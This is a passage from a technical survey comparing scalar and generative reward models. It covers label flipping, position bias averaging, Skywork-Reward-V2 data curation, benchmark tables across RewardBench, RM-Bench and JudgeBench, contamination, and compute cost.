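A preference for short answers can look like robustness. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, which Liu and colleagues scored through its implicit reward, got 69.4% of hard comparisons right but only 57.5% of easy ones. Anyone claiming that generative models resist style better should therefore report accuracy on both hard and easy comparisons, and include a scalar model corrected for style bias as well as an ordinary one. PRISM's loss requires only a difference between two scores, so a developer could apply it to an answer-only model too.

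### Wrong labels

A scalar model trained on deliberately corrupted labels can change a lot even when its accuracy does not. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* found that moderate label flipping left accuracy largely intact but moved the predicted probabilities towards 0.5. Flipping 30% of UltraFeedback's labels even improved the model's calibration, as the average difference between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.18 to 0.09.

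On average, flipping a share of the labels at random changes the loss in the same way as label smoothing. With 30% flipped, the score gap that minimises the loss for a pair with a clear preference is 0.85. The equivalence no longer holds when training repeats the same data, because the flipped labels stay the same in every epoch and a large model can memorise them individually. *Beyond Binary Preferences* reports that, with five epochs of training, accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 75.7% when half of the labels were random.

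Wu measured the shrinking gap in two small scalar models trained on pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. Flipping about 16% of the labels halved the average gap for DeBERTa, an older type of language model. Halving it for Gemma-2-2B took about 33%. The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half of them flipped, although Wu appears to use a different correlation coefficient for each figure.

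When half the labels are flipped at random, they carry no information about length or anything else. A model that still ranks responses by length must have got that bias from its starting weights or the training process. So a length bias alone is not evidence that a finished reward model has overfit to the annotators.

These experiments trained scalar models, and a matching test with a generative model is hard to find. If an answer-only model kept its initial judgment after training on meaningless labels, that would be direct evidence for the head-start argument. If the model also came to rely on length, the pretrained output layer would offer little protection.

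The closest claim comes from image generation. *RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reasoning model trained to critique images before scoring them beat open scalar models without using a special loss for noisy labels. However, the pipeline also filters the data. A larger model is given the human preference and writes a rationale for it, then has to recover the preference from the rationale alone, and only 72% of rationales pass. Like STaR's filter, this step may remove many wrong labels, so the result can't be credited to reasoning alone.

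### The order of the two responses

*GRAM* averages both orders of the responses because a generative model's verdict can depend on which one comes first. Let s be the log-odds with which the model favours response X on its merits, and b its preference for whichever response comes first. The log-odds of choosing X are

- s + b when X comes first
- s − b when X comes second

Averaging the log-odds from the two orders removes the bias and leaves s. With s = 0.5 and b = 0.8, the model chooses X with probability 0.79 when X comes first and 0.43 when it comes second, so its verdict flips. The average log-odds are 0.5, which gives X a probability of 0.62.

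The gain in accuracy has a simple upper limit. Pairs on which both orders agree keep their verdict. On the others, one order is right and the other wrong, so a single random order gets half of them right. If the verdict flips on a share f of pairs and averaging settles a share q of those correctly, accuracy rises by

f × (q − 0.5)

The gain from averaging can't exceed half the flip rate. If 15% of verdicts flip and averaging gets 65% of those pairs right, accuracy rises by about 2 percentage points.

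*GRAM* found that its answer-only model led the scalar model by about 6 points on RewardBench, but only the answer-only model used averaging. Given the limit, averaging could account for the whole lead only if at least 12% of verdicts flipped and it settled all of them correctly. If it settled a more plausible 65% of them correctly, about 40% of verdicts would have to flip. Averaging may well explain part of the lead, but probably not all of it.

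Running a reasoning model once in each order helps less, because the model assigns nearly all the probability to one verdict once it has written a rationale. Two conflicting runs therefore produce a tie instead of a weighted average. The developer can then sample more rationales in both orders, which takes more compute, or discard the pair, as Raychev and colleagues did when training their policies. Discarding the pair avoids rewarding a response for its position, but it also removes the close comparisons, from which an already good policy has the most to learn.

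## Scalar and generative models on public benchmarks

Public benchmark scores show what each kind of finished reward model can achieve, but they can't isolate the effect of output format. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) describes the RMB benchmark as 25,845 test instances from 49 practical applications. Early results on RMB favoured generative models. GPT-4o, used as a judge without further training, scored 73.8% and the reasoning model RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-32B scored 73.0%, while a leading scalar model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, scored 70.5%. In July 2025, however, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters scored 86.4%.

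### What better data did for scalar models

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) introduced that model in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, selected 26 million of them, and trained eight scalar models with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The table compares their best scalar model with its 2024 predecessor, which has the same Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct base. The PPE benchmark has one part based on human votes and another based on checkable answers.

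| Benchmark | 80,000 pairs (2024) | 26 million pairs (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 93.1 | 96.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 71.8 | 84.1 |
| PPE, human preference | 62.2 | 77.3 |
| PPE, correctness | 62.5 | 83.4 |
| RMB | 66.6 | 86.4 |
| RM-Bench | 64.7 | 92.8 |
| JudgeBench | 62.9 | 80.0 |

The selection began with people using search engines and language models to check labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues then trained a scalar model and retrieved pairs from the unchecked pool that were similar to the human-checked pairs the model got wrong or predicted with low confidence. If the model gave the right choice a probability p of 0.5 or less, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs. Otherwise they retrieved 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, so a pair at 0.6 brought in four and a pair at 0.9 only one. A group of language models labelled the retrieved pairs by vote, with similar human-labelled pairs in the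 prompt as examples. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. The researchers checked the remaining millions automatically, using the trained reward models and, where these disagreed with a label, more language-model judgments.

In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unselected pairs didn't improve on the starting model, while about 290,000 selected pairs were enough to beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter scalar model on average. In a smaller test, filtering raised the average score by 0.1 points when language models did it alone and by 2.3 when people did it. The gain also depended on the annotators' instructions. Annotations from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the starting model by 0.4 points, compared with 3.2 points when people followed the full procedure with outside tools.

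Model size seems to have mattered less. *Patterning in Practice* trained a 9-billion-parameter scalar model on the 2024 data and got 66.9% on RM-Bench, close to the 67.6% of a 27-billion-parameter model trained on the same pairs. The smallest of the 2025 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 74.4%.

So a scalar head with enough well-chosen data can match generative models on these benchmarks. Generative models could still overfit less, because that claim compares models trained on the same pairs. With data from 40 sources, fewer subjects and styles are new to the scalar model, so it may do well because it rarely has to generalise far. It also learned from labels that generative judges helped to produce.

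Reasoning may be able to replace some of this data. Wu and colleagues' reasoning model used about 1,300 times fewer pairs than the scalar Skywork model with the same Qwen3-8B base, but scored 5.6 points higher on RM-Bench and only slightly lower on RewardBench and JudgeBench. The pairs also differ in quality, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Recent standings

The most recent side-by-side results come from *Skill-RM* (2026), which proposes a generative judging system built on Qwen3.5 models. Its table also includes a variant of the best Skywork model trained with additional pairs, whose labels Liu, Zeng and colleagues had judged wrong and reversed.

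| Model | Type | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, extra pairs | scalar | 86.5 | 96.0 | 83.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | scalar | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | scalar | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| Skill-RM, Qwen3.5-27B | generative | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |
| Skill-RM, Qwen3.5-122B | generative | 82.9 | 84.2 | 85.2 |
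| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B | generative | 71.0 | 83.9 | 56.1 |
| Rubric-RM-8B, 5 votes | generative | 67.3 | 80.6 | 44.4 |

Neither format leads on every benchmark. The best scalar model ranks first on RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, and a generative system ranks first on JudgeBench. Scores vary much more within each format than between the best models of each. JudgeBench scores need careful interpretation, because a result of 44.4% is below chance. Ties, or verdicts that change with the order of the responses, may count as errors there, and response order does not affect a scalar model's verdicts.

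Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared their models by category on JudgeBench with o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model used as an untrained judge at its highest effort setting. Their 8-billion-parameter scalar model (without the extra pairs) scored higher than o3-mini on knowledge questions (76.6% to 67.5%) and about the same on mathematics. It scored much lower on logical reasoning (75.5% to 89.8%) and code (78.6% to 100%). More preference data may teach a model which facts and explanations are sound, but tracing a program's behaviour often takes several steps, and a scalar model has to do it in a single pass.

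On *RewardBench 2*, where a model has to pick the one good response out of four, the same scalar model scored 98.4% at spotting answers that miss the point of the question, compared with 80.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini scored higher on mathematics, 89.8% to 77.6%.

The paper also reports that eight of the 18 best scalar models in its own experiments had trained for two epochs, so a second epoch does not always do the damage developers fear.

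### One dataset, two base models

*HelpSteer3-Preference* trained scalar and generative reward models on the same comparisons, each judged by at least three people. It used a 70-billion-parameter base for the scalar models but had to switch to a 49-billion-parameter reasoning model for the generative ones. The table gives percent accuracy for models trained on all the data and for models trained only on the multilingual part. Each generative score uses one judgment from the model.

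| Category | Scalar, all data | Generative, all data | Scalar, multilingual | Generative, multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, chat | 73.6 | 73.7 | 86.2 | 77.2 |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 82.7 | 91.4 | 82.4 | 91.9 |
| RM-Bench, code | 66.1 | 75.0 | 66.8 | 74.7 |
| RM-Bench, safety | 91.4 | 90.6 | 94.1 | 92.9 |
| RM-Bench, overall | 78.5 | 82.7 | 82.4 | 84.2 |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 63.0 | 71.4 | 66.2 | 64.9 |
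| JudgeBench, reasoning | 69.4 | 73.5 | 71.4 | 74.5 |
| JudgeBench, mathematics | 82.1 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 87.5 |
| JudgeBench, code | 71.4 | 76.2 | 59.5 | 73.8 |
| JudgeBench, overall | 68.9 | 75.1 | 69.4 | 72.3 |

The generative models consistently outscore the scalar models on mathematics and code. On chat they score the same or lower, with a gap of as much as 9 points after multilingual training. Averaging 32 judgments raises the score of each generative model in the table by 1.3 points on RM-Bench overall and by 3.5 to 4 points on JudgeBench.

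These leads can't be credited to the output format, because the base model also changed. The 49-billion-parameter model's mathematics score on RM-Bench barely varied with its preference data, staying between 91.2% and 92.7% across four training sets, including the older HelpSteer2 data. The scalar models ranged from 74.1% to 84.5%. This looks more like an ability the base model already had than better generalisation from the labels. Testing that would require results for a scalar head on the 49-billion-parameter model and for that model before preference training, but the paper's main results include neither.

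The choice of base model can have a large effect on scores. Two Skywork models of the same size were trained on the same 26 million pairs with the same loss, but the Llama version scored 10 points higher on RM-Bench than the Qwen3 version. That is more than twice the 4.2-point difference between the scalar and generative models trained on all the HelpSteer3 data.

### Strong and weak domains

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built scalar and generative reward models on the same base model, Gemma-2-27B. Their generative model, DeepSeek-GRM, writes its own criteria for each question, assesses the responses against them and scores each one from 1 to 10.

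| Test | Scalar | Joint scalar | Generative, one judgment | Generative, 32 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preference | 68.3 | 65.8 | 64.7 | 65.3 |
| PPE, correctness | 66.7 | 64.8 | 59.8 | 60.4 |
| RMB, helpfulness pairs | 83.0 | 83.3 | 80.5 | 79.8 |
| RMB, harmlessness pairs | 51.0 | 55.5 | 76.1 | 77.0 |

The scalar models were better on three of these four tests. They scored much lower on RMB entirely because of harmlessness, where the ordinary scalar model was close to chance. Liu, Wang and colleagues still conclude that scalar models have much stronger biases towards particular domains, but a scalar head can learn harmlessness from suitable data. On RMB's harder harmlessness test, which requires picking the best of several responses, the scalar model from this experiment scored 33.6%, DeepSeek-GRM 57.0% and the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, which is also scalar, 82.8%.

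DeepSeek-GRM was also trained on about a million general instruction examples that the scalar models were not trained on. Removing these examples from the training data of a version without reinforcement learning lowered its average score over four benchmarks from 68.8% to 63.3%. The examples may have taught DeepSeek-GRM how to handle harmful requests, which could explain its lead on harmlessness.

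The overall ranking is uncertain too. The paper gives its ordinary scalar model a RewardBench total of 81.7% and the joint scalar model 87.1%, but the category scores average 87.1% for the ordinary model and 81.7% for the joint one, so the totals appear to be swapped. If the category scores are right, the ordinary scalar model averages 70.0% over the four benchmarks, about the same as the 69.9% for a single DeepSeek-GRM judgment. Voting raises the generative model's average to 71.0%, or to 72.8% when a separate scalar model first discards the less reliable half of the judgments.

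The base model matters a lot to a reasoning judge, as results on code show. DeepSeek-GRM scored 50.1% on PPE's Python problems, no better than guessing, while the scalar model scored 68.8%. *HelpSteer3-Preference* found the opposite, with generative models beating scalar ones on code. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest that a generative judge needs strong reasoning ability to examine such answers thoroughly, and the 49-billion-parameter reasoning model probably had more of it than Gemma-2.

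### How benchmarks can flatter a whole family

How generative models compare with scalar ones depends largely on which scalar models a paper includes. Zhang and colleagues reported 82.7% on RM-Bench for their mix of breadth and depth rationales, 10 points ahead of the only scalar model in their comparison, which dates from 2024. The 2025 Skywork scalar models score 82.6% with a Qwen3-8B base and 92.8% with a Llama base. Chen and colleagues also compare their generative models with older scalar ones and leave out the 2025 Skywork series, as does *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026). A reader of these papers could easily conclude that scalar models as a class had fallen behind.

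Small differences in scoring also make results harder to compare. Zhang and colleagues list the 2024 Skywork model at 79.7% on RewardBench 2, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues list it at 71.8%. The higher figure seems to come from comparing responses in pairs, where guessing gives 50%, instead of choosing one response from four, where guessing gives 25%.

Choosing a model by its benchmark score also inflates that score. *HelpSteer3-Preference* trained nine scalar models on different parts of its data. They averaged 70.5% on JudgeBench, and the best scored 73.7%. JudgeBench has about 350 pairs, so one model's standard error is about 2.4 points, and chance alone could produce this spread. Reporting only the best model may add 3 points that wouldn't appear on new pairs.

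Related models can make a format look more reliable than it is. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model or very similar training data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes one such link, between INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B and the 2024 Skywork model. If the shared data happen to suit the benchmark, these models will all score well, and 20 high scores provide little more evidence than a few.

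RewardBench favours models trained on GPT-4's preferences, because GPT-4 chose the correct response for some of the benchmark's difficult chat prompts. Developers have also had years to adjust their models to RewardBench. *RewardBench 2* found that scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed less for other groups' models than for the paper's own, which had not been tuned to either benchmark. The paper took this as a possible sign that other groups had tuned their models to the old one. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning.

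A model trained on tens of millions of public pairs is at particular risk of contamination, where test material also appears in training. Most benchmarks reuse existing prompts, but about 70% of those in RewardBench 2 are previously unreleased questions from users. The Skywork data cut the error rate on RewardBench 2 by 44%, so familiar prompts can't explain the whole improvement. However, Zhou and Li tested scalar models, including the Skywork series, on prompts asking for particular styles, and none scored above 70.0%.

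Researchers soon begin using new benchmarks for development as well as testing. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) develops instructions for its judges on 500 RewardBench 2 cases and tests them on the rest. The test cases are separate but come from the same benchmark, so the result measures in-distribution accuracy. The paper also leaves out the category that checks whether a model treats equally good answers alike.

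A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee a useful reward, either. *HelpSteer3-Preference* trained the same starting policy with each of three scalar reward models. The policy began at 62.4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts. Training with the model that scored highest on RM-Bench, at 82.4%, raised it to 69.8, while training with an older model that scored 70.7% on RM-Bench raised it to 80.7.

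### Cost per judgment

*HelpSteer3-Preference* estimates that a generative judgment takes more than 100 times as much compute as a scalar score from a model of similar size, because the scalar model does the equivalent of generating one token and the generative model generates hundreds. Voting over 32 generative judgments raises the ratio to more than 3,200.

This counts only the tokens written, but both kinds of model also have to read the prompt and the responses. For an average comparison in the dataset, a model that reads both responses together reads about 1,500 tokens, while a scalar model that reads the conversation once with each response reads about 2,200. A 500-token rationale would bring the generative model's total to 2,000 tokens, so the two models could need a similar number of arithmetic operations. With 32 votes, the generative model would need about eight times as many as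 the scalar model.

Time is the bigger problem, because a model reads many tokens at once but writes them one after another. Wu and colleagues' judge took more than 200 times as long to give a reasoned verdict as an immediate one. Running several judgments in parallel adds little delay, as Liu, Wang and colleagues point out, but each one still uses compute. In reinforcement learning, comparing a response with eight anchors and taking eight votes on each comparison requires 64 written judgments for a single reward.

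Developers can avoid most of this computation by using generative judges to label the scalar model's training data, as the Skywork project did. The judges generate each written judgment once, during data preparation, and the scalar model scores every later response in a single pass.
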